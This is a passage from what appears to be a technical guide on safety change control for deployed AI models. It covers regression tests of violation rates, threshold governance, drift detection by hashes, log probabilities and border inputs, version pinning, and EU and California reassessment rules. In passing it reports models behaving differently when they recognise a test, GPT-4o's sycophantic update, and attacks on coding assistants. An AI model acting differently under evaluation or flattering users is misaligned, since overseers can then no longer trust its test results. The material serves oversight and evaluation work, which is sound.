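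The changed verdicts are also worth reading individually. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of attacks on AI programming assistants, compared Qwen3.8-27B with its predecessor Qwen3.5-27B on 812 combinations of task and harness. Attackers compromised the old model but never the new one on 310 combinations, and the new model but never the old one on only five. The new model is plainly better on average, but if one of those five involved deleting a customer's data, a safety team would want to know before release.

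### Small losses that add up

Even a strict limit on how much the violation rate can rise in each release does not limit the total rise over many releases. If a hypothetical model starts with a violation rate of 1% and the rate rises by 0.5 percentage points in each of ten consecutive releases, it ends at 6%.

| Version | Violation rate | Change from the last version | Change from EX70B-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
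| EX70B-7 | 1.0% | | |
| EX70B-8 | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| EX70B-9 | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| EX70B-12 | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| EX70B-17 | 6.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

A team that applies the upper bound properly would rarely let this happen, because a version that is truly 0.5 points worse passes only about 5% of the time. A team that compares only the two observed rates would pass it about half the time. Smaller losses get through either way. With 4,900 shared prompts and the same share of changed verdicts, a version that is truly 0.2 points worse passes about 75% of the time, and ten such releases would triple the violation rate to 3%. Teams also tend to try again after a failure. If they submit five candidates that are each 0.5 points worse, and the test results are independent, at least one will pass about 23% of the time.

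The remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed older reference as well as with the last version. The reference can be any version the developer still considers acceptable, as long as it does not change automatically with each release. If the margin against EX70B-7 is 1 point, a version as bad as EX70B-9 should fail, even though it is only half a point worse than its predecessor. An absolute limit, such as the 2% in the content-policy entry, gives further protection.

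The Frontier Model Forum says developers can judge acceptable risk against a fixed historical standard or against the risk that other available models already pose. It warns that the second method can lead to "risk creep", since each developer adds a little to a level that others have already raised. But a fixed standard may hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead. Some current capability thresholds use fixed references. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in making biological or chemical weapons with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

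A reference version eventually stops being useful, for example when the service gains tools that the old model could not operate. When the team chooses a new one, it should record how much the rate had already changed from the old reference. Otherwise each new reference resets the measured change to zero, and the losses can start adding up again.

### Changing a threshold or a test

A change to a safety threshold should have its own record and an approver who is not responsible for the release. If the release team can edit a threshold in the same change as the model, a version with a violation rate of 2.1% can pass because somebody raises the limit from 2% to 2.2%. A new threshold should also apply only to versions whose results nobody has seen yet.

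Large developers already do something like this for their public frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text by the date it takes effect and logs the differences. OpenAI presents material updates to a board committee and publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a new OpenAI threshold after it is in use.

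The reasons are the most valuable part of such a log. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates research. The threshold depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Staff had asked whether a model would cross it if the overall pace of progress stayed level but would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic decided that it would not, and explained that the threshold is meant to capture the onset of rapid self-improvement. Because Anthropic gave its reason, a reader who disagrees with the decision can respond to that reason.

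These procedures cover the broad thresholds but not the pass marks of individual tests, which a developer could weaken without changing its public framework. Anthropic said in 2024 that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. That is reasonable, but someone outside the release team still has to approve them. The reasons below can justify a revision if the proposer supplies the evidence.

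| Reason | Evidence | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated test | Every recent version scores near 0% or 100%, while harder items still separate them | Add harder items and keep the old ones as a check |
| Leaked test | Items or close copies appear in the training data, or the model does much better on them than on fresh items | Replace the items and keep the new ones out of training |
| Recognised test | The model mentions being tested, or behaves differently when testers remove the clues | Rewrite the items to resemble real use |
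| Faulty test | Wrong reference answers, or errors by the grader | Correct the faults and score again |

A leaked or recognised test is worse than a saturated one, because its results may still look informative. A model that has learned to refuse the exact prompts in the test set will score well but may comply with slightly different ones. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a persistent set of prompts, which makes versions comparable, and on a fresh set, which can expose this kind of failure. xAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that a model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. This problem is harder to fix, because more realistic tests may only postpone it as models improve.

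Reviewers should also look closely at claims that a test is faulty. Berriche and colleagues used disagreement among models to flag suspicious reference answers and had an automated checker examine 998 of them. The checker confirmed 238 errors and found 653 false alarms. A team that deleted every question on which its model disagreed with the answer key would have removed many more good questions than bad ones.

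A test can change while its name stays nearly the same. The contents page of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists "MASK-Rectified", apparently a revision of the test behind the old 50% limit. xAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on August 12 and corrected the results for MASK and three other tests five days later. Logging the corrections was good practice, but if the old limit had still applied, someone would have had to decide which version of the test it referred to and whether 50% was still the right number.

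When a test changes, old scores can't be compared with new ones until the team scores the older model versions again. If only the grader or scoring rule changed, the team can regrade the stored answers without rerunning those versions. If the items, prompts, tools or token limits changed, it has to run the older versions again, which requires their archived weights and serving software.

Suppose the hypothetical team replaces its grader. The old grader flagged 20 of the reference version's 2,000 answers, and the new one flags 32 of the same 2,000, so the rate rises from 1% to 1.6%. Whether the team should raise its 2% limit in proportion, to 3.2%, depends on the 12 extra answers. If people read them and agree that they are violations, the old grader was missing harm, and the limit should stay at 2%. If they are false alarms, the team should correct the new grader's instructions before it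 considers a higher limit.

The order of work matters too:

1. Fix the new test and give it a version number.
2. Run or regrade it on the last approved version and the fixed reference.
3. Compare the old and new verdicts, and read the answers on which they differ.
4. Propose a threshold and margin, with reasons, and have them approved.
5. Only then look at the results for the version that is waiting for release.

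Regrading sometimes shows that a version already in public use would have failed. The team should keep the original result, add the new one with its date, and treat the finding as a possible safety problem in the live service.

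## Checking that the running service matches the baseline

A service can drift from its approved baseline without anyone deciding to change it. The operator can catch this by comparing its machines with the manifest. Customers, researchers and regulators usually see only the service's answers, so they have to use statistics to infer a change.

### Checks the operator can make

The hash check at loading stops a server from starting with unapproved weights, but the server may then run for weeks. If the team approves EX70B-8 in that time and one server misses the update, that server will keep running EX70B-7, whose files passed every check at start-up. Each server should therefore keep reporting the hashes it loaded, so that a central program can compare them with the current baseline.

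The same program can compare live settings with the manifest. It should read them from the running process, because a command-line option can override the configuration file. It should also check for live settings missing from the manifest, such as an extra source of documents. For the system prompt, it can replace the date and the user's name with placeholders and then hash the result. The program needs its own read-only copy of the manifest. If the deployment tool can write to both the manifest and the service, one mistaken edit may change both, and they will still match.

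Files and settings can match the baseline even when the model's answers are wrong, as they could with Anthropic's compiler bug. Fixed test prompts can catch such faults if the operator bypasses the router and sends them to every type of chip and every group of servers. The operator can briefly take a server out of use and run the prompts in a batch of fixed size. For most models, the token probabilities should then exactly match a stored reference for that chip type, so any difference is a sign of change. The prompts should include long inputs and dangerous requests as well as easy questions.

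If the invented service has 800 chips and uses eight for each copy of the model, testing all 100 copies every hour means 2,400 tests a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 24 false alarms a day, and engineers would soon mute the alarms. Raising an alarm only after three failures in a row would cut this to about one false alarm a year, if the failures are independent, but would delay a real alarm by two hours.

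Each alert needs an owner on duty who has the authority to act on it. The invented team might use this scheme:

| Check | How often | Owner | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of weights, tokenizer and template | At loading, then hourly | Serving lead | Take the server out of use |
| Live settings | Every 5 minutes | Serving lead | Restore the last approved value |
| Finished system prompt | Every new template, plus a sample of requests | Safety lead | Restore the last approved prompt |
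| Fixed prompts on each chip type | Hourly | Inference engineer | Take the group out of use |
| Dangerous requests through the whole service | Daily | Safety lead | Read the answers, then decide on rollback |

Only the last check has much chance of finding a fault in the baseline itself. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update gave too much weight to users' short-term approval. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports that OpenAI rolled the update back within four days. OpenAI had released the update deliberately, so the updated model would have passed a hash check.

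### What CCC-07 asks for

Control CCC-07 in the AI Controls Matrix requires "detection measures with proactive notification" for changes that deviate from the baseline. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines, auditors check that monitoring covers development, staging and production. They also look for measures of the model's behaviour, safety, speed and reliability, and of the systems that distribute it, including whether every region runs the same version. Alerts should rank safety problems separately from performance problems and include example outputs.

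The most useful item is a controlled test, in which auditors introduce a fault, such as an altered file or a mismatched version, and check whether the right team gets an alert of the right severity in time. The team in our invented example could do this by raising the filter cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 on a server that has no users, then timing the response. Without such a test, nobody knows whether an absence of alerts means that nothing is wrong or that the alarm is broken.

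CCC-07 sets no maximum time for detection and no minimum size of change, so a monthly check might comply. Under the guidelines, auditors also look for automated remedies. Some, such as returning traffic to a stable version, restore an approved state. Others adjust safety filters or inference settings, which would move the service further from its baseline unless somebody had approved those adjustments and their limits beforehand.

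### Comparing samples of answers

An outsider can't hash anything, and the answers vary even when nothing has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore treated the problem as a statistical comparison of two sets of answers:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date.
2. Put the same prompts to the service now.
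3. Score the similarity of each pair of answers by how often they match, position by position.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets: average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.
5. Conclude that the services differ if chance alone would rarely produce so large a distance.

The tester chooses the test's false alarm rate. At the common level of 5%, 20 comparisons of unchanged services should produce about one false alarm.

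Comparing answers requires only their text, but it is expensive and misses small changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimated that collecting one 50-token answer to each of 25 prompts every hour would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. They also deleted random or small weights from five models of up to 8 billion parameters, and comparing answers detected the change reliably only when half the weights were gone.

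*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares a service with an authentic copy of the model that the auditor runs locally. The test avoids queries that a provider could recognise, because a dishonest provider could send those to the genuine model. The auditor needs the weights, so the test suits open models or a developer checking other companies that host its model.

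### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the answer. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone, since a shift from 60% to 58% is visible even if the answer stays the same. The 2025 method from Chauvin and colleagues works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and save the log probabilities of the top tokens (up to 20).
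2. Repeat this, for example once an hour, to build up an old sample and a new one.
3. Average each token's log probability within each sample. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
4. Compute the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

*S* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ(old) − *a*ᵢ(new)|

5. Shuffle the responses between the two samples many times and recompute *S*. The share of shuffles that give at least the observed *S* is the p-value.

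*m* is the number of different tokens and *a*ᵢ is the average for token *i*. Shuffling the labels "old" and "new" shows how large *S* tends to be by chance, which accounts for the small fluctuations that server load causes.

Hourly sampling costs about 14 cents a year. The method reliably detected both a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation and the removal of about 0.1% of the weights. Fine-tuning with LoRA, the small add-on described earlier, was much harder to detect. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

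The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of 710 working endpoints (each one model from one provider) returned them. Operators have log probabilities for every model they run, and could use this method where an exact comparison is impractical.

### Border inputs

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get nearly the same sensitivity from output tokens alone. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely output. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie.

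Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, and an update gives one of them a lead of 0.02 in the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. At temperature *T*, that token's probability becomes

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.02/*T*))

At a temperature of 1, this is 50.5%, and a tester would need tens of thousands of samples to distinguish it from 50%. At 0.01, it is 88%. With an ordinary prompt, where one token is well ahead, the same update would have no visible effect at low temperature. The paper proves that if there is a tie, the signal from nearly any small change grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, while without one it disappears.

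The procedure has four steps:

1. Send many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Choose five of these border inputs and sample each 50 times as a reference.
3. Later, sample each one three more times.
4. Compare how often each token appears. If prompts that used to give two answers now give only one, the model has probably changed.

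In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm whenever a token appears in one sample and is absent from the other. With *k* equally likely tokens, *n*₁ reference samples and *n*₂ new ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most

*k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₁ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₂

With 50 reference samples and three new ones, a prompt with two equally likely tokens will give three identical new answers 25% of the time even if nothing has changed. The method therefore averages over several prompts. With five, an unchanged model will give three identical answers on every prompt only about 0.1% of the time. The two tokens should also be about equally likely, because if one already appears 90% of the time, three identical answers are the normal result and are little evidence of a change.

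| | Comparing answers | Token probabilities | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text | Log probabilities, on 23% of endpoints | First token and low temperature; ties found on 78% of endpoints |
| Cost of hourly monitoring | $146 a year | $0.14 a year | $2.20 a year |
| Smallest change detected | Half the weights removed | One step of fine-tuning | One step of fine-tuning, somewhat less reliably |
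| Overall score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| False alarms | Set by the tester, often 5% | Set by the tester | About 0.1% with five even ties |

The score is the chance that a test reacts more strongly to a changed model than to an unchanged one. The last column comes from the 2026 paper, which used nine models and a wider range of changes, so its score is only roughly comparable with the other two. The costs also cover different amounts of work, since 14 cents pays for one request an hour, which the tester pools over many hours, and $2.20 pays for a full test of 15 requests every hour.

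Providers can unintentionally make the sensitive methods unusable. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests more expensive. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's API doesn't accept a temperature setting from version 2026-10-21 onward, so a tester there can't lower the temperature to look for border inputs. Batch-invariant serving would probably remove many border inputs too, because it eliminates the variation that partly makes the ties visible.

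### What surveys of live services found

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability because the weights are public. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details.

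The survey probably missed smaller changes. It compared each day's responses with the previous day's and counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. That keeps false alarms rare, though the rate is unknown because the providers didn't confirm any changes. A change that spread through a provider's servers over a week could have gone unnoticed, since each day's responses would have been much like the previous day's.

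Using border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public record confirmed one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model twice the size. Customers could have learned this from the provider's changelog, but not from the model name in their requests.

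Unofficial resellers are a separate problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found, for example, that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave statistically different answers from the official models on two benchmarks. According to the paper, passing this comparison doesn't prove that a service is faithful to the official model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

Ristea and Mavroudis instead used evidence from a provider, the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI's older interface returns, which is meant to identify the configuration behind each answer. They sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six model names between March and May 2026. The four dated names, which are supposed to be fixed, returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints each, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers for any name. They conclude that a later reader can't use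 the fingerprint to tell which system somebody tested.

That conclusion seems right, but the count doesn't show that the models' behaviour changed 163 times. The 2025 survey of token probabilities covered 19 OpenAI endpoints, including one of the same dated versions of GPT-4o, and found no changes. The survey and the count cover different periods, so OpenAI may have become less consistent since the survey. More likely, many fingerprints reflect small differences in hardware or software that barely affect the answers. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the fingerprint covers, has marked it as deprecated, and leaves it out of its newer interface.

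### What a model name promises

A pinned name, or snapshot, is supposed to refer to one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can move to another version. *Model Version Pinning*, a control from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, requires every production request to name an explicit version. This prevents the most obvious kind of drift, but how much pinning holds constant depends on the provider.

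| | Pinned name | Moving alias | Notice of retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Snapshots keep "performance and behavior" consistent | Some undated names, such as gpt-4o | At least 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones; as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration stay fixed | Short names for models before Claude 4.6 | At least 60 days |
| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | Names ending in "latest" | Earliest shutdown dates for stable models; at least 2 weeks for previews |

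A customer can't always tell a pinned name from an alias by looking at it. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated version of that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has one undated name, gpt-6-astra, under "Snapshots", in a list that covers both snapshots and aliases. A customer's baseline should therefore record the name, what the provider promised about it, and the date.

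Google moves its "latest" aliases to a new version with every release, and that version can be a preview or experimental model. On May 19, 2026, for example, it moved gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3.5 Flash (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). Google gives two weeks' notice by email, which is a short time to repeat a full set of safety tests. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes a safer kind of alias that moves only to stable models.

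Notice periods matter because retirement forces a change on everyone who pinned the old version. Anthropic stays close to its minimum. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026 and shut it down on November 30. It also promises not to retire newer models before a set date, such as November 9, 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2, a year after release. OpenAI's stated notice period is longer, at six months, but on October 14, 2026 the company gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The complaint in a thread on the OpenAI community forum was that this came "without required notice". The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but the announcement in OpenAI's table cites neither. Customers with slow approval procedures should probably plan for 60 days' notice from any provider.

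A provider that promises not to change a model's weights can still change much of the service around them. Anthropic, which is unusually open about this, says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change while the model's name stays the same, and that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. This exception matters a lot for safety, because a new filter can make a customer's test results obsolete.

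A provider could return the identifier of its approved baseline, such as EX70B-7, with every answer and publish what changed between baselines, but the customer would still have to trust that the identifier was accurate. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a stronger option, attestation, in which protected hardware signs each answer together with a report of the exact weights and configuration. Any change to either produces a different report. Attestation requires the provider's cooperation, special hardware and a system for managing keys that AI services don't yet have, and it fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system. Customers would also need a list of approved configurations, since a large service may legitimately run dozens at once.

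### When a difference matters

A detected difference may be harmless. On one endpoint in the 2025 survey, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflected a superficial change to the tokenizer. A new version of a maths library can also shift every probability slightly without making the model more or less likely to refuse a dangerous request. As a method becomes more sensitive, more of the real differences it detects will be harmless.

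The opposite error, missing a real change, is more serious. If the operator of the invented service raised its filter cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9, an outsider who sent the letter "x" every hour would see no change, because no filter blocks "x" at either setting. The test would also miss a fault that affected only long documents. Testing only the first token can miss changes later in an answer, such as a setting that makes the model stop sooner. An outsider who cares about safety should add a small set of borderline requests and track how often the service refuses them. This costs more and detects only fairly large changes, but it measures behavior that matters for safety.

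None of these methods identifies the cause, because new weights, a different chip and an edited system prompt can all change the same probabilities. An outsider can repeat the test from another account or region to see how widespread the change is, save the answers with their dates, and ask the provider. The operator can search for the cause by running the same prompts with the old weights and the new software, then with the new weights and the old software, and swapping one item at a time until the difference disappears. This works only if the baseline includes a copy of each item, and it is much faster if the logs show which items changed in the hours before the alarm.

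## Deciding which changes need a new safety assessment

A developer that changes its service 20 times a week can't repeat the whole safety assessment each time. The EU's code of practice gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for evaluating most kinds of severe risk. At that pace, a team doing one assessment at a time would finish about 12 a year. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand which changes get a full assessment, which get a quick test and which only need an entry in the record.

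### A scale of four levels

The invented team might sort its changes like this:

| Level | Response | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Update the manifest | A chip replaced with the same model; new help articles from an approved source |
| 2. Light test | Automated regression and safety tests, taking hours | New release of the inference engine; new chip type; stricter filter cut-off; reworded line in the system prompt |
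| 3. Targeted assessment | Thorough tests of the risks that the change could affect, with people reading answers, taking days | Compression from 8 to 4 bits; looser filter cut-off; new web-browsing tool; fine-tuning on 1,000 examples |
| 4. Full reassessment | Tests of every severe risk, with full elicitation, taking weeks | New base model; long reinforcement-learning run; fine-tuning access for customers; release of the weights |

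The type of change sets the starting level, because the team knows the type before it runs any tests. A bad test result then raises the level. Lowering it should require a written reason from someone outside the release team, because otherwise engineers with a deadline will assign most changes to level 1.

The level of assessment a change needs depends on its direction as well as on the item being changed. Lowering the filter cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 blocks more messages, so the main concern is that the service will refuse harmless requests, which a light test can measure. Raising it to 0.9 lets more messages through, so it needs a targeted assessment.

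Changes can also interact. A browsing tool may be fairly harmless in a model that stops after five steps, and a longer reasoning budget may be harmless in a model without tools, but together they could let the model carry out a long task on the open web. The team should assess together all changes that ship in the same month, and compare the result with the last fully assessed baseline.

### The EU Code's rules for reassessment

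The most detailed public rules on this question are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which is for providers of models with "systemic risk", a legal category meant for the most capable models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Providers that haven't signed must still by law assess and reduce systemic risks, and show in some other way that they do so adequately.

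In August 2026, the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Lawmakers amended the AI Act this summer, but the delays described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mainly concern high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The enforcement date for general-purpose models stayed the same. The AI Office expects to start with technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

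Under Measure 1.2 of the chapter from the European Commission, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and have to describe and justify in their safety frameworks. The triggers can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses to answer) or affordances, such as access to tools. These evaluations can be automatic and don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous testing. If the results are worrying, the signatory widens or deepens the assessment, or carries out the full process.

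The full process has four steps: identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards and start again if they aren't. A signatory can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. This makes the full process much easier, but only if the developer's baseline records exactly what the earlier assessment tested.

Measure 7.2 concerns the Model Report, the document in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The report must also include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For the invented model, the list might read:

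```yaml
# INVENTED EXAMPLE. Part of the safety justification for EX70B-7.
justification_fails_if:
  - the model solves 12 or more of the 60 hacking tasks
  - violations exceed 2% on the content-policy test
  - a published jailbreak gets past the filter in over 5% of attempts
  - the service gains a tool that can write to outside systems
  - customers gain the ability to fine-tune the weights
```

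Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The chapter gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions stated under Measure 7.2 has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through more post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
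3. People use the model differently, or developers have built it into other systems in new ways.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. Outside developments, such as better testing methods, suggest that the assessment was materially wrong.

The last two grounds can apply even if the developer hasn't changed the model. Ordinary change control would miss them, because nobody files a change request when someone else publishes a new jailbreak.

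The trigger depends on the justification rather than on the change itself, so it is stricter when the developer has written the justification precisely. If the developer writes only that "safeguards are robust", almost nothing will clearly undermine the justification, but if they list the five conditions above, anyone can see when one has been met. Martino Lena (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, arguing that providers still partly define the criteria that the AI Office enforces and don't have to disclose their choices about what counts as conclusive evidence.

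| Event | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger point arrives | Light evaluation | At the trigger point |
| A deliberate change undermines the justification | Full process and updated report | Before the change reaches the market |
| Something else undermines it, such as an incident | Updated report | A reasonable time after the signatory learns of it |
| Six months pass, for one of the signatory's most capable models | Updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
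| The signatory confirms an update | Access for the AI Office | Five business days |

The second row matters most for change control because it rules out shipping a major update before assessing it. A signatory can still send the complete report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory promptly sends an interim report with its justification.

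The six-month rule has three exceptions. A signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

### The "similarly safe or safer" test

Appendix 2.2 lets a signatory rely on a comparison with another model, called a safe reference model. The new model passes for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

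1. The signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Minor gains in capability don't count if they don't materially increase the risk.
3. There is no known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, that suggests a material increase in risk.

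Signatories must also add a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in what they know about the reference. A model that passes doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk. If the reference later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

This is a sensible way to avoid testing a near-copy from scratch. For a small distilled model, for instance, lower capability is good evidence of lower risk. But the second condition is about capability, and many changes, such as some of the compression in Kadadekar's experiments, affect how readily a model misuses the capability it already has. The third condition should catch a loss of refusals, but it covers only "known" differences, and a team that never tested refusals wouldn't know of any. An auditor could reply that published studies of compression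 are a reasonable ground for suspicion. A developer can avoid this argument by adding a refusal test to the light benchmarks.

Appendix 2.1 of the Code requires a reference model to have gone through the full assessment process and to have a Model Report. A model already on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 is exempt from this requirement if the signatory has enough information about it and no reason to think its risks unacceptable. These rules should limit long chains in which each model is approved because it resembles the last, although "negligible" differences could still add up over several comparisons with different references.

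### Company frameworks and California law

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet the Code, but the wording is looser in several places.

| | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Light evaluations | At trigger points that signatories must justify | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| Every six months | Provide an updated report | Determine whether to update the report |
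| Exception for unchanged models | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
| Exception for a successor | The signatory will release a more capable model within a month | OpenAI plans to do so |
| Deliberate changes | Full process finished before the change ships | Update follows an assessment; no deadline given |

The third row could make a practical difference. Suppose the invented model becomes no more capable but starts to deceive users more often, or gains access to a payment system. The Code's exception for unchanged models would no longer apply, but OpenAI's still could. OpenAI might well update the report anyway, because it also promises to do so whenever something materially undermines the basis for accepting the risks. The public document only summarizes OpenAI's EU framework. The AI Office receives the unredacted version, which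 may be stricter.

The three best-known company frameworks have all moved away from using effective compute as a trigger for a new safety assessment. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, it doubles the effective compute of a given run.

| Company | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
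|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | More than 2 times the effective compute (2023) | Deployments that could plausibly reach a new threshold; major changes in deployment, such as releasing weights (2025) |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | 4 times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements (2024) | Risk reports every three to six months, with extra analysis when a significantly more capable model is released (2026) |
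| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | 6 times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | First external release of a new frontier model; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance (2025) |

In the older triggers, the companies chose 2, 4 and 6 for the same purpose, which suggests that nobody knew the right value and that the numbers make these triggers look more rigorous than they are. The newer triggers are closer to what matters but harder for an outsider to check. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a version has "meaningful new capabilities", and the release team usually prefers one answer.

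California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies a similar test by law. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires these larger developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a modification is large enough for a new report.

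OpenAI also uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under this law, but the document's stated grounds for updating a Model Report cover models subject to the EU Act, and it doesn't define a substantial modification for California. Its light-evaluation triggers broadly include "the release of an updated model", but they don't establish when Californians should expect a new report. A developer could fill this gap with a table like the four-level scale and a rule that every level 4 change counts as substantial.

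The law also requires large developers to send the state's emergency-services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models never released to the public. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

Changes in who has access are easy to overlook. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that evaluations have mostly covered standard public deployment. They have less consistently covered settings such as trusted-access programmes, which give selected users abilities or permissions that the public lacks. If the invented developer turned off its biology filter for 200 approved laboratories, the weights and the public service would stay the same. But the risk would now depend on how well the developer checks those laboratories,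 which no test of the public service would measure. Such a programme belongs at level 3 or higher.

### Compute as a trigger

Regulators like compute because they can estimate it before training starts and compare it across companies. The EU Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

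A common approximation is six operations per parameter per training token. For the invented model, that gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

so the model is below both lines, and the Safety and Security chapter wouldn't apply to it automatically. With the same architecture, the developer could train it on another 8.8 trillion tokens before crossing the EU's line. The Commission could still designate it as having systemic risk.

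There is now much stronger evidence that a fixed threshold in raw compute becomes less useful over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. If Kaplan counted operations as California does, most of those releases fall below the state's definition of a frontier model. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with this finding because laboratories need a lot of it to discover better methods. But those methods make the compute used in the final training run a poor measure of what the resulting model can do.

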